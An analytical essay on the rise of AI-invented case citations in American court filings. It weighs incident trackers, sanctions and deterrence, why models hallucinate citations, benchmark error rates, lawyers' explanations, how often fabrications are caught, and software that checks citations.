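Pfefferkorn notes that small practices make up much of the American legal profession. The 90% figure would mean little if small firms also did 90% of the litigation, a comparison she does not make. The Federal Bar Association's survey found that 39% of lawyers at large firms used AI in 2024, nearly twice the figure for all respondents. Yet large firms hardly appear on the list, so the rate of AI use is a poor guide to which lawyers end up there. Large firms have staff to check citations and can pay for full legal databases. They may also be better at settling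 an embarrassing error with the other side before a judge writes about it.

### Testing the explanation on lawyers alone

If growing use of AI explains the rise, it should explain the rise among lawyers, whose use is the best documented. Lawyers also had the most warning, through guidance from bar associations and long coverage of *Mata* in the legal press, and their licences were at stake.

Vaquill counts 14 decisions for American lawyers in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 10 October. The 2025 and 2026 counts fit Langham's. Langham does not split the 2024 total of 37 American incidents by type of party, but Vaquill's 14 would be 38% of that total, close to lawyers' share in later years, so the count is plausible.

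Incidents involving lawyers rose almost fifteenfold between 2024 and 2025, but the number of lawyers using AI cannot have grown that much. If 27% used it in 2024, the number of users would have grown less than fourfold even if all the remaining lawyers had started in 2025. The table divides the rise in incidents by several measures of growth in use.

| Measure of growth in use | Growth | Rise in incidents left to explain |
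|---|---|---|
| From 27% of lawyers to all of them (the upper limit) | 3.7-fold | 4.0-fold |
| Share using general AI tools, 27% to 69% (8am) | 2.6-fold | 5.8-fold |
| Share using those tools for research, 14% to 40% (8am) | 2.8-fold | 5.3-fold |
| Complaints with AI text, 3.5% to 10.5% (Shah and Levy) | 3.0-fold | 4.9-fold |

Even if the share of lawyers using AI had grown from the Federal Bar Association's lower starting figure of 21% to 100%, a threefold rise would remain unexplained. Lawyers must also have used AI in more of their filings, checked its output less well, or been caught more often.

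The fifteenfold figure is probably too high. It starts from only 14 cases, and chance alone could have made that number anything from about 8 to 23. Charlotin also had to find the 2024 decisions in retrospect. He told Cronkite News that he saw perhaps two cases a week before spring 2025 and two or three a day by October, so the apparent surge began around the time he started collecting. A separate search of court orders, Bloomberg Law's *More AI-Using Litigants Getting Caught Hallucinating* (2025), found a sevenfold increase in 2025 for lawyers and self-represented litigants together. Although that analysis appeared in October, before the year was over, it suggests the true rise was closer to sevenfold or tenfold than fifteenfold.

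Whether we can conclude that lawyers became more careful depends on how much detection improved. 8am's survey shows 2.6-fold growth in users. If each user also prepared twice as many filings with AI, which is a guess, N rose about fivefold. If incidents rose sevenfold, the product of p and d rose by about 40%, and p fell only if the detection rate, d, rose by more than that. If incidents rose fifteenfold, d would have had to almost triple before we could infer any fall in p. The smaller increase in detection is easy to believe for a year in which judges and opposing lawyers were learning to look for invented cases, while the larger one is possible but needs evidence.

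Changes in the tools also make it harder to tell how much of the rise comes from more people using AI. Liu and colleagues found that newer ChatGPT models put more citations in each document than older models did, so a lawyer who is as careful as before has more chances to miss an invented case.

Growth in use explains the 2026 rise much better. Lawyers' incidents rose 74% from 2025 to 10 October 2026. The share of law firm attorneys using AI at least three times a week also rose 74%, from 27% to 47%. The exact match is a coincidence, and the incident figure will grow as Charlotin adds the rest of the year. But growth in use no longer leaves a large part of the rise that only careless lawyers or more vigilant judges could explain.

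Incidents involving lawyers rose about as fast as those involving self-represented litigants, who have no licence to lose. There were at most 23 American incidents in 2024 that did not involve lawyers, and 308 in 2025 that involved self-represented litigants, so incidents in the latter group rose at least thirteenfold. If the threat of bar discipline had made lawyers much more careful, their incidents should have risen more slowly. This is weak evidence against a strong effect, because lawyers' use of AI may have grown faster than everyone else's, which would hide an improvement in their care.

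### Are the lawyers who get caught outliers?

Roberts wrote in June 2025 that the known cases are outliers and the vast majority of lawyers who use AI do so responsibly and verify its citations. eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad* (2026) makes a similar argument, and one commenter there called the numbers "concerning but not alarming".

Known incidents are rare, at 0.6 per thousand federal cases, so nearly every lawyer who files something stays off the list. But Roberts gives no figures on how many lawyers verify citations, and the list can't be used to work them out, because lawyers who never check but have been lucky are missing from it, just like those who always check.

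Repeat offenders account for only about a tenth of Pfefferkorn's 114 cases. She found five lawyers involved in more than one case. Four had two each, and the fifth, a family lawyer, had four within 30 days. The remaining cases involve lawyers with a single known incident.

The rarity of fabrications also does not explain why they increased. If a fixed small share of users were careless, incidents would rise in step with use, but in 2025 they rose faster than use did. The outlier view could still be right if the lawyers who took up AI in 2025 were less careful than earlier users, or if courts were catching a larger share of fabrications. In either case, a low overall rate would be compatible with penalties that do very little, since most lawyers would be checking their citations anyway.

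### How to isolate the effect of a sanction

Rodriguez reads the growing number of cases as a sign that Rule 11 does not deter lawyers enough. That may well be right, but showing it requires an estimate of how many cases there would have been without the sanctions.

A sanction is in one way easier to study than the arrival of ChatGPT, because it happens on a particular date in a particular court. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, for example, a federal court in northern Alabama responded to false citations on 23 July 2025 by disqualifying three lawyers from the case, publicly reprimanding them and referring them to the state bar. According to Vaquill, the court said that reprimands and modest fines had not deterred people enough. A researcher could compare briefs filed in that court before and after the sanction with briefs filed in similar courts over the same period.

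This design is called difference-in-differences, and Zhang and colleagues used it for their comparison with prisoners. Suppose 1.0% of briefs in both places contained a fabrication before the ruling, and afterwards the rate was 0.9% in northern Alabama and 1.4% elsewhere. A simple before-and-after comparison would credit the ruling with a fall of 0.1 points. The better estimate is 0.5 points, because without the ruling northern Alabama's rate would presumably have risen to 1.4% as well. This assumption is the weak point, and the researcher would have to support it by showing that rates in the two places had been moving together before July 2025.

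The researcher should draw a random sample of briefs by filing date, much as Shah and Levy sampled complaints, and check every citation in them. Tracker counts would be unreliable for this comparison because judges and opponents learn from a prominent ruling to look for invented cases. Recorded incidents in Alabama could therefore rise even if the number of fabrications fell.

News of the ruling would also reach lawyers in the comparison courts. *Mata* was in newspapers around the world within days, so a later study comparing New York with other places would have found little difference even if the case had deterred lawyers nationwide. The design can therefore measure only the extra effect of a sanction on lawyers near the court that imposed it. Comparing lawyers with self-represented litigants in the same court would help measure the effect of sanctions such as bar referrals, which threaten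 only lawyers.

Zhang and colleagues, Shah and Levy, and Cohen-Sasson all study who goes to court and how, but none of them estimates how a sanction affects later filings. One reason may be the number of briefs such a study would need. If 1% of briefs contain a fabrication and a ruling halves that rate, a study would need about 11,000 briefs in each of four groups (two places, before and after the ruling) to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Shah and Levy's 200 documents a year would be far too few. Most researchers could not check 44,000 briefs by hand, but software can now do much of the checking. In a test by Liu and colleagues, an AI agent with access to legal databases caught every citation to a nonexistent case.

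## Why users do not see that a citation is invented

A sanction can make AI-assisted filings more reliable only by getting people to check more before they file. People mostly check what looks doubtful, and an invented citation looks like a real one. Many lawyers who filed one have told courts that they suspected nothing. The way AI tools produce citations makes this claim more plausible than it sounds, even though it served the lawyers' interests.

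### How a model produces a citation

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking one of those it calculates are more likely to come next. Its training data include briefs and judgments, so it easily reproduces the form of a citation. Landmark decisions appear in the data so often, always with the same numbers, that the likeliest tokens are also the correct ones. An obscure decision may appear once or not at all, but the model can still complete the citation with plausible names and numbers, as ChatGPT did with *Varghese*.

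Unless an AI tool also runs a search, it does not compare the citations it generates with a list of real decisions. Real and invented citations appear in the same form and the same confident tone. Parts of an invented citation can also be genuine. Liu and colleagues give the example of "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348", where the volume and page lead to a different case, *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* A hurried lawyer who typed in the numbers and saw a case come up might move on without reading its name.

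Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, argue that a model that predicts text well must sometimes invent things, even under ideal conditions. It has to give some probability to every plausible statement, including false ones that it cannot tell from true ones. Their result applies to models trained only to predict text, and the further training that companies do can make models invent less.

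*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why the problem survives this further training. It compares models to students in an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" is worth zero, so guessing always gives a better average score. If a wrong answer lost c points, guessing would improve the average score only when the chance of being right exceeded c/(1 + c). With a nine-point penalty, a model would do best to leave out any citation that was less than 90% likely to be right. Most tests that developers use to compare models have no such penalty. Three of the paper's four authors work at OpenAI, and all four want the main tests to change their scoring.

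Demir tested whether models decline to choose when no option is correct, using questions from CaseHOLD, a collection of passages in which an American court cites a case and states its holding, the point of law that the case decided. The model is given the passage without the holding and has to pick the right one from five candidates. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", and in 1,670 of the 5,314 questions replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case. On those questions, six generative models still picked a holding 38% to 86% of the time. When the correct holding was there, they wrongly chose "none" on fewer than 8% of questions. A lawyer would want the opposite bias, because an unnecessary "none" leads to one extra search, while a wrong citation can lead to a sanction.

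These figures probably overstate the problem for someone using a leading model. Demir tested mostly small, cheap models on their lowest reasoning settings, and the worst result came from GPT-4o-mini, an old model. Every option was a real holding, so the mistake resembles misrepresenting a real case more than inventing one. The most cautious system in the study, a specialised model that returns probabilities instead of text, picked a wrong holding in 30% of the questions without a correct one, but its caution also led it to reject 26% of the questions that had one.

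The risk of an invented citation is greatest in obscure case law, where lawyers most need help. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models about research papers and artworks, some obscure and some entirely made up. The models declined to answer more often about the made-up items than about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that obscure items leave a few traces in the training data, enough to prompt a guess. Much case law is similarly obscure because most decisions attract little comment.

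### How often models invent citations

The clearest measurements of invented citations to American case law come from Liu and colleagues at Princeton. They wrote 92 prompts asking for legal documents like those in which courts had found fabrications, and gave them to eight versions of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, each of which had been the default for free users. The answers contained over 8,000 case citations, which they checked in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. They counted a citation as invented if no such case existed or if the case name did not match the volume and page.

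The early models invented about 25% of their citations. The best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, invented 1.23%, but GPT-5.1 invented 6.57%, a difference too large to be chance. Part of the reason may be that later models cite less familiar cases. The typical case cited by GPT-3.5 had more than 500 citations in other documents, while the typical case cited by one GPT-4o version had 105. The invention rates exclude real cases cited for points they do not support, so the total share of faulty citations must be higher. But the researchers modelled the prompts on filings that had gone wrong, and ordinary requests may be easier.

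GPT-5.1 is now about a year old, and much stronger models have appeared since. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models on 500 questions from Thai court decisions and checked each statute section they cited. Answering from memory, Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections and invented none. Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of the 4,940 it cited, and Gemini 4 Argon one of 3,692. The cheaper GLM 5.3 Flash invented 14.9% of the sections it cited, and one small open model invented 53%.

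American case citations are harder to get right than Thai statute sections, because a guessed section number in a well-known code usually exists, while a guessed case name, volume and page almost never match a real case. *LegalCiteBench* (2026) asked 21 models to recall citations from American judgments without looking anything up. All scored below 7 out of 100, and most gave a misleading answer more than 94% of the time instead of declining. Some of those answers may name real but wrong cases, so the 94% figure does not measure how often the models invented citations.

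Programmers have a similar problem when AI models name software packages that do not exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) found that five recent models invented between 3.63% and 5.02% of the packages they named, while the best model of 2024 invented 3.59%. The five did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

The best current models very probably invent far fewer cases than GPT-5.1 did, which lends some support to Charlotin's view that better tools explain the falling number of incidents in 2026. But the gap between the best and worst models is now very large. An answer from a model that invents one section in seven looks as authoritative as one from a model that invents almost none, and many users don't know which kind they are using.

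### From a citation to a brief

Small error rates add up over a document. If each citation has a probability r of being invented, and the errors are independent, a brief with n citations has a probability of 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ of containing at least one invented case. At GPT-4o's lowest rate, 1.23%, the probability for a brief with 20 citations is 1 − 0.9877²⁰, or 22%.

| Share of citations invented | Average number in 20 | Chance of at least one in 20 | Chance of at least one in 40 |
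|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (early ChatGPT) | 5 | 99.7% | almost 100% |
| 6.57% (GPT-5.1) | 1.3 | 74% | 93% |
| 1.23% (best GPT-4o version) | 0.25 | 22% | 39% |
| 0.05% (upper limit for Claude Fable 5.1 on Thai statutes) | 0.01 | 1% | 2% |

The last row uses 0.05% because the true rate could be as high as about that, even though none of the 6,157 sections was invented. The row illustrates what such a rate would mean for a brief and does not predict how Claude would perform on American cases.

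The final column matters because newer models put more citations in each document. If a lawyer moves from a tool that gives 20 citations to one that gives 40, the error rate must halve for the risk to stay the same.

Invented citations in a brief are probably not independent of one another. Fan and colleagues found that 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in later answers, because the model works from the whole conversation, including its own mistakes. In *Mata*, the fabrications clustered after several rounds of questions. At the same average rate, clustering lowers the chance that a given brief contains any invented case but raises the number in the briefs that do. In an extreme case, a tool with an average rate of 6.57% could invent two-thirds of the citations in one brief out of ten and none in the rest. The chance that a brief contains an invented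 case would then be 10%, rather than the 74% calculated by assuming independence.

Even a 10% rate would be far too high for someone who files every week without checking. At the rates of 2024 and 2025, users stayed out of trouble only if they looked up the citations or nobody else did.

### Legal research products and web search

Professional research products reduce the problem but do not eliminate it, although lawyers often hear that they can avoid it by using one instead of a chatbot. These products search a database of real documents and give the results to the model before it answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The evidence on how much this helps is limited. Demir cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues in which commercial legal research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, though their makers had advertised some of them as free of hallucinations. In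 an earlier study, general-purpose models hallucinated on at least 58% of queries. These rates are per query, so they cannot be compared with the Princeton rates per citation, and the products have since changed.

Independent tests of the big publishers' current products are scarce. Briefly's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* describes a later comparison of three smaller legal products with ChatGPT. All four scored within four points of each other and at least matched a group of lawyers. But Practice Source's *Vals Legal AI Research Report Published.. 'The Big Players Didn't Play'* notes that the largest companies did not take part. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a review of the research, reports that studies appear slowly while the tools change quickly, and that each study measures a different task.

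*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) states that the known court incidents come largely from consumer chatbots rather than legal platforms. That may be true, but the trackers are weak evidence for it because courts identify the tool in only a minority of cases. Some cases do involve legal platforms. According to Demir, a federal court in New York examined filings in October 2026 whose author had relied on a Westlaw AI tool and admitted not checking its output.

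The evidence is better for models that can search for themselves. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models from the first half of 2026 on 413 questions written by practising lawyers. The models had a case-law database and web search. An answer passed only if it met every requirement and its sources checked out. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed on 42.9% of questions with these tools and 8.7% without them. In 4.3% of all runs, an otherwise complete answer failed because a link was invalid or did not lead to the authority it claimed. Most failures therefore had other causes, such as a missing authority or a wrong conclusion. On 5 November 2026, the top score on Vals AI's continuing version of the test (*Legal Research Bench*, 2026) was 55.77%.

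Web search also changes the kind of error models make. Fan and colleagues measured separately how often a model's source did not exist and how often the source failed to support the claim. On questions about scientific research, web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's rate of nonexistent sources from 38.6% to 7.0%, but 29.5% of its claims still lacked support in the source. It cut GPT-5.2's rate from 28.1% to 6.4%, but 51.6% of its claims still lacked support. On legal questions, about a third of the claims from both models had a nonexistent or unsupportive source even with web search, and searching did not improve GPT-5.2's results.

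If this pattern holds for briefs, better tools will misstate real cases instead of inventing cases. A user who clicks on the citation will find a real decision and may feel reassured, but will have to read it to catch the error.

A product with a search function may also fail to use it. In the Thai test, the models that searched invented almost nothing, while several small ones did not use the search tool and answered from memory. One of these, a model trained specifically on Thai legal text, never searched and invented 19.4% of the sections it cited.

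### Why a good record makes people stop checking

Users would soon learn to check a tool that invented half its cases. If it invents only 1.23% of its citations, a user sees about 80 real ones for every invented one, and someone who looks up ten will find nothing wrong 88% of the time. That person has correctly learned that the tool is usually right and may reasonably decide that further checking wastes time, but every citation in a brief has to be real. Spot checks don't help much either. If one of a brief's 20 citations is invented, a lawyer who looks up five has a 75% chance of missing it.

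In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people steered and managed fuel in a flight simulation while an automatic system watched for malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunctions the system missed. After about 20 minutes, people whose system had been steadily reliable or steadily unreliable overlooked far more of its failures than people whose system kept switching between the two. People monitored the system well when they had no other task. The experiment suggests that busy people stop monitoring a tool that behaves consistently. It did not involve lawyers, who have hours to review a draft and know that they will sign it.

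Restrepo and colleagues apply the idea to legal drafting. In their simulation of the *Mata* research, the model produces six pieces of sound legal analysis in a row and then an invented case, just when the lawyer has come to trust it. The simulation illustrates how this could happen, but the switch after six steps is little evidence of how ChatGPT behaves, because they reduced the model to one simple component and chose the numbers that represent sound and false content themselves. Their practical point, that a few accurate opening paragraphs do not guarantee the rest, does not depend on the physics.

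Checking also takes up the time the tool was meant to save. *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a study of AI answers about Canadian case law, argues that subtle errors make verification the bottleneck. It warns of "verification debt", where the time a lawyer saves on drafting is lost to checking the answer. The study did not measure this in a controlled experiment. If it is right, lawyers who check properly save little time compared with those who don't.

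### What lawyers told the courts

404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* draws on court records in which lawyers explained themselves. Reporters started from Charlotin's list, which then had just over 410 cases, and bought the records. The explanations fall roughly into four groups, though many lawyers gave more than one.

Some lawyers said they did not know that AI invents cases. A California lawyer whom an appeal court fined $10,000 claimed not to have known that it often does so, and therefore had not checked the quotations. A New York lawyer also said they had "no idea", and blamed vertigo and malware as well.

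Other lawyers said they were rushed. A lawyer in Indiana had three days to write a brief. A Michigan team was assembling about 1,500 pages of exhibits for a midnight deadline when, they said, the internet connection failed and they skipped some of their usual checks. Liu and colleagues cite three more cases from 2025 and 2026 in which lawyers blamed a lack of time.

The most common explanation was that somebody else had written the text. A Florida lawyer handling an appeal for free had hired a freelance paralegal, read the draft and filed it without reviewing the authorities. A Hawaii lawyer had hired another lawyer by the day, and a Texas lawyer blamed a law clerk. The lawyers who signed these filings may never have seen the AI tool or its warnings.

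The last group said the AI was inside software they already trusted. A Louisiana lawyer reported checking citations in Westlaw Precision without realising that it included AI-assisted research. In Washington, a lawyer who had used Westlaw for twenty years switched to Lexis and its AI assistant, then ran the brief through the writing aids Grammarly and ProWritingAid. The lawyer said that quotations and a non-existent case had got into the document unnoticed. Of everyone in the collection, this lawyer came closest to testifying directly about complacency, writing of the Lexis assistant, "I have never had a problem or issue using this tool," and admitting to having ignored its warning to double-check.

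All of this testimony comes from people trying to avoid punishment. Judges often need to find bad faith before they can impose a sanction, so lawyers have a reason to say "I did not know" whether or not it is true. Blaming a contractor or a software company also makes the signer look careless instead of dishonest. Some of the claims are hard to test. The Louisiana lawyer could not produce the research history because the colleague who had generated the citations was by then suspended from practice. The account does not establish that Westlaw invented the cases.

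The sample is also selective, because it contains only people whom a court caught and who then formally explained themselves. It therefore cannot show how common each cause is among everyone who files fabrications. People may blame an assistant most often because that is the most comfortable excuse.

The lawyers' admissions are more reliable than their excuses. Many lawyers conceded that they had filed the document without looking up every case, which is the failure the rules punish. The Hawaii lawyer, whose sanction was $100, told 404 Media that nearly every lawyer uses AI to some degree and that it only becomes a problem when a court catches them. The lawyer added that other local sanctions had gone unnoticed because people did not know what to search for. If many lawyers think like this, the problem is that they expect not to be caught, and better knowledge of the tools would not change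 that.

### Which of these causes a penalty could reach

The threat of punishment should have the most effect on lawyers who miss invented citations because they are in a hurry. A lawyer who knows that AI invents cases but skips the check to meet a deadline is weighing an hour of work against the risk of a penalty, and a larger or more likely penalty changes that choice.

Penalties can also affect delegated work, because they fall on the person who signs the filing, and that person can set rules for everyone else. The Texas lawyer told the court that staff must now supply a printout of every cited case with the relevant passage marked. This rule works even if the lawyer never learns which staff use AI. The lawyer made this promise to a judge who was deciding on a punishment, so it is weak evidence of what the office did six months later. Still, other lawyers could adopt the same rule before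 being sanctioned.

A larger fine does not deter people who do not know the risk. News of a sanction may teach them that chatbots invent cases, but an on-screen warning or an hour of training could too. Ignorance is becoming a poor excuse for lawyers, though. Restrepo and colleagues list guidance from the American Bar Association and several state bars, most of it from 2024, that directs lawyers to understand what generative AI can get wrong before they use it for clients.

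Warnings about AI are less effective when the AI is built into familiar software. A lawyer who learned from *Mata* not to trust ChatGPT may avoid it but still rely on an AI assistant inside a research database or a grammar checker. More publicity about chatbots would not correct that mistake, though clearer labelling by the software companies might.

One objection is that none of this matters, because a signer can always look up the case. To obey Rule 11, lawyers need to open each decision before citing it. They don't need to understand language models, just as they never needed to know why a junior had miscopied a citation. Opening the decision catches an invented case whether it came from ChatGPT, a contractor or a grammar checker, and reading the passage catches most misrepresentations too. For lawyers, this seems to me the right answer to who is at fault.

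The habit of looking up citations is a weaker answer to whether penalties will work. It protects only people who have it, and a long run of correct citations weakens it. People can also look something up by asking another AI tool. The Louisiana lawyer thought the citations had been checked.

Self-represented litigants have more trouble following the advice. Liu and colleagues cite rulings in which courts recognise that many of these litigants do not know AI can invent cases and have no subscription to a legal database. A commercial search can cost up to $100. CourtListener is free, but it lacked about 10% of the citations that Liu and colleagues extracted from federal appeal briefs written before chatbots, so a litigant who finds nothing there cannot be sure that the case is fake. In Canada, where the free database CanLII covers nearly all recent judgments, a tribunal could fairly say that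 checking takes "a simple search".

An American litigant could still avoid filing invented cases by citing only decisions they have found and opened, though they would have to leave out some real ones. But somebody has to tell them this before they file, and reports of sanctions against lawyers are an unreliable way to do it.

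## How often fabrications are caught

Nobody knows what share of the invented citations in court filings are caught. A lawyer who doesn't check citations risks a penalty only if someone else checks them, so the detection rate matters as much to deterrence as the size of the fine. Changes in the rate also affect the trackers' counts.

### Who might notice, and what it costs them

The opposing lawyer usually has the most to gain from checking for fabricated cases. Finding one damages the other side's credibility and can now bring in money. Bloomberg Government reported in December 2025 that opponents often point out invented cases, and that the biggest awards were coming because opponents had learned to ask for the cost of contesting the filing. A law firm in Illinois and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that found their fake citations. Most of the money in such awards probably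 covers arguing about the citations rather than finding them.

*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free lookup page on CourtListener that shows whether a citation leads to a case, one citation at a time. Developers can check a whole brief at once against more than 18 million citations. Checking takes more time or money when a citation does not turn up and the lawyer has to search a paid database, or when the case is real and somebody has to read it to see whether it supports the argument.

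Judges and their law clerks, the lawyers who help them research and draft, can make the same checks but have many more briefs to read. A federal judge in Laredo, Texas, wrote that the court had "scant resources to spare" for tracking down AI citations. A New York magistrate judge who found five invented cases in a motion complained of having to research lawyers' misconduct instead of settling a routine procedural question. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* cites a New York appeals court's warning that unchecked AI output can take up "countless hours" of opponents' and courts' time.

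Judges and opposing lawyers may each assume that the other is checking. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes a New York appeal in which the judges, preparing for oral argument, noticed at least three apparently fictitious cases in a brief and ten more that misrepresented the law. One judge asked the opposing lawyer, who had good reason to attack the brief, why they had not raised the errors. The lawyer had apparently either missed the fabrications or kept quiet about them.

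Editors at the legal databases usually flag a fabrication only after a court has found it. According to UNC Law Library, Westlaw attaches its warning within a day or two of adding a decision that discusses unverified citations. Both databases have also occasionally linked an invented case to a real case at the same volume and page, which makes the fabrication look more genuine.

### When nobody has a reason to look

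If nobody opposes a motion, the judge may grant it without checking the authorities it cites. A case that settles while a motion is pending may end before anyone has read the brief closely. When neither side has a lawyer, only the court is likely to notice a fabrication. Even a careful opponent may ignore a doubtful citation if the argument is going to fail anyway, because challenging it would cost the client money without changing the outcome.

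Judges, too, sometimes rely on what the parties submit. Broadband Breakfast's *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* reports that in March 2026 a California appeal court reprimanded a trial judge who had signed an order without checking the parties' citations.

Opposing lawyers can fail to catch fabrications even in a contested case. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a lawyer sued a Mississippi city over unpaid fees, and both sides filed briefs containing invented cases. ABA Journal's *Federal judge removes 4 plaintiffs and defense attorneys over AI errors* reports that the court discovered this in November 2025, when it reviewed the briefs and could not locate some of the authorities. Nothing in that account suggests that either side had challenged the other's citations.

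Each side had two lawyers, one from outside the state who used AI and a local one who was supposed to vouch for the filing. Mississippi Free Press (2026) reports that both local lawyers said they did not use AI in their own practices. One signed without checking the sources, and the other let a colleague sign for him. The city's lead lawyer, Kathryn Williams, was a partner in a firm whose policy required lawyers to verify AI output. The fabrications still reached the judge, even though four lawyers were involved, the firm had a policy, and each side had an opponent who could have checked its filings.

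On 8 June 2026 Judge Sharion Aycock removed all four lawyers from the case and ordered them to pay between $1,000 and $3,500 each. She also barred the two out-of-state lawyers from the district's courts for two years. One of them, Kathleen Wilson, had apologised at a hearing in January and testified that she did not know AI could invent sources. She then filed more fabrications in a Louisiana bankruptcy case, and the court there sanctioned her in March. Getting caught had not made her check her sources, although Aycock had not yet imposed any penalty.

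Lawyers who have not verified their own citations have an extra reason not to challenge the other side's, because an accusation could prompt the judge to check both briefs. If many lawyers hold back for this reason, which one case is not enough to establish, opponents could become less reliable at catching fabrications as more lawyers use AI.

### Attempts to bound the rate

A common measure of the problem divides known incidents by all litigation. LexBlog's *What AI hallucinations in law actually are* arrives at one documented hallucination for every 41,000 American cases filed since January 2023. The article acknowledges that this leaves out fabrications nobody caught, and that most of the cases may not have involved AI. The figure is a lower limit on how common fabrications are and does not show what share of them are caught.

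The incident counts are compatible with courts catching almost every fabrication or almost none, depending on guesses about how litigants use AI. Langham's figures imply roughly 340 federal incidents in 2025, if two-thirds of the American total were in federal courts. Litigants filed about 247,000 federal civil cases in fiscal 2025. Suppose a tenth of those cases included a brief researched with AI. If courts caught every fabrication, only 1.4% of those briefs contained one. If instead nobody checked their citations, and 22% of the briefs contained an invented case (the figure for 20 citations from the best version of GPT-4o), then about 5,400 briefs contained one and courts caught 6% of them. If nobody checked and 40% of cases included an AI-researched brief, courts caught less than 2%.

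Estimating missed decisions from the overlap between trackers does not narrow the range of possible catch rates, because a fabrication that nobody notices cannot appear on any list. Courtready, a Canadian company that makes legal research tools, built its count by searching published decisions for the phrases judges use when they cannot verify an authority. Another tracker could find decisions that use different words, but both would still miss any fabrication that no judge wrote about.

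The overlap method could work by comparing the fabrications found by two groups who check briefs. Suppose law clerks check every brief in 1,000 cases, without seeing the opponents' objections, and find 40 with invented cases. Opponents independently object to ten, including eight of the clerks' 40. The estimated total is then 40 × 10 / 8 = 50, so opponents caught a fifth. The true share they caught would probably be lower, because both groups would tend to catch the crudest fabrications and miss the same subtle ones.

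### Fabrications in judges' own orders

A few judges have failed to detect invented cases and have repeated them in orders or come close to doing so. Michael Wilner, a retired judge appointed by a federal court in California to handle part of a case, initially believed the fake citations in a brief and "almost" put them into an order. He caught the error only because he noticed that he could not verify some of the citations. Ars Technica's *Judge admits nearly being persuaded by AI hallucinations in court filing* (2025) reports that he ordered the law firms to pay $31,100.

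In another Mississippi case, the fabrications came from the judge's chambers. In July 2025 Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, attributed to the law phrases that are not in it, and cited declarations by four people who do not appear in the record. Wingate later explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, on an early draft that the court published by mistake.

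The state's lawyers pointed out errors within two days. Wingate replaced the order, but the corrected version still cited an appeal decision that does not exist. The news site Mississippi Today questioned that citation the same month. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit addressed the citation fifteen months later, on 22 October 2026, when it cancelled the later injunction and gave the case to a different judge. The court imposed no sanction.

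This case was unusually prominent, and state lawyers and reporters read the order closely. An invented citation in an ordinary order would get much less attention. The case provides little evidence of how often judges miss fabrications in parties' briefs, since no party filed these. But it does show that noticing a false citation and getting a court to acknowledge it are separate steps, and the trackers generally depend on both. Wingate had also removed the original order from public access, so an audit of the public record might have missed it. The appeals court could examine it only because the state's lawyers had attached a copy to a later motion.

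### What audits can find

The most reliable way to measure detection is to check documents that nobody has complained about. Courtready did this for nearly 2,500 decisions that Canada's Federal Court published between January 2025 and August 2026. Mach (2026) explains in *Organization's audit of Federal Court decisions finds dozens of inaccurate citations* that Courtready's software compared each cited case's name with its citation code, and staff read both decisions when the two did not match. They found one error in each of 38 decisions, about 1.5% of the total.

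Courtready's co-founder thinks these were innocent mistakes, not signs of AI use. They still stayed in published decisions, some perhaps for more than a year, until an outsider looked for them. The audit covered judges' writing, so it gives no rate for lawyers or self-represented litigants. But it shows that a small company can check thousands of documents, and that human error produces a background rate of mistakes, which any audit of filings would have to subtract. An audit could estimate that rate by running the same check on briefs from before ChatGPT, then treat only the increase above it in later years as a possible effect of AI.

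Medicine has had a larger audit, in which researchers found more than 4,000 fabricated references in nearly 3,000 biomedical papers (Fortune, 2026). One paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Because the researchers searched the papers themselves, this tenfold rise does not depend on readers becoming more suspicious, whereas a rise in court trackers' counts could partly reflect that. The medical rates do not apply to law, where briefs have opponents and lawyers often write them in days, but the same kind of search would work on court filings.

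### How well software can check citations

Liu and colleagues built a test of 1,300 short excerpts to see how well AI can check citations. A thousand came from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had chatbots, and the researchers planted errors in half of these. The other 300 were AI-written statements of what a court had decided, which the researchers checked by hand.

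The test covers five kinds of error. The citation may lead to no case, or to a different case from the one named. The page number may be wrong, a quotation may differ from the original by a word or two, or the brief may misstate what the court decided.

The researchers report the checker's recall and precision on the 390 excerpts they kept for testing. Recall is the share of errors that the checker finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct.

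| Checker | Errors found (recall) | Alarms that were correct (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without search | 58.2% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5 with search | 84.4% | 40.8% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 76.1% |

GPT-5 with search found far more errors than Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but most of what it flagged was not an error. It caught 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misstated holdings, but only 52.8% of wrong page numbers, partly because the free databases often lack the official page numbering. It was also slow, averaging 15.3 steps on excerpts that typically contained two citations, while the longest brief the researchers collected has more than 1,000. Newer, stronger models would probably do better.

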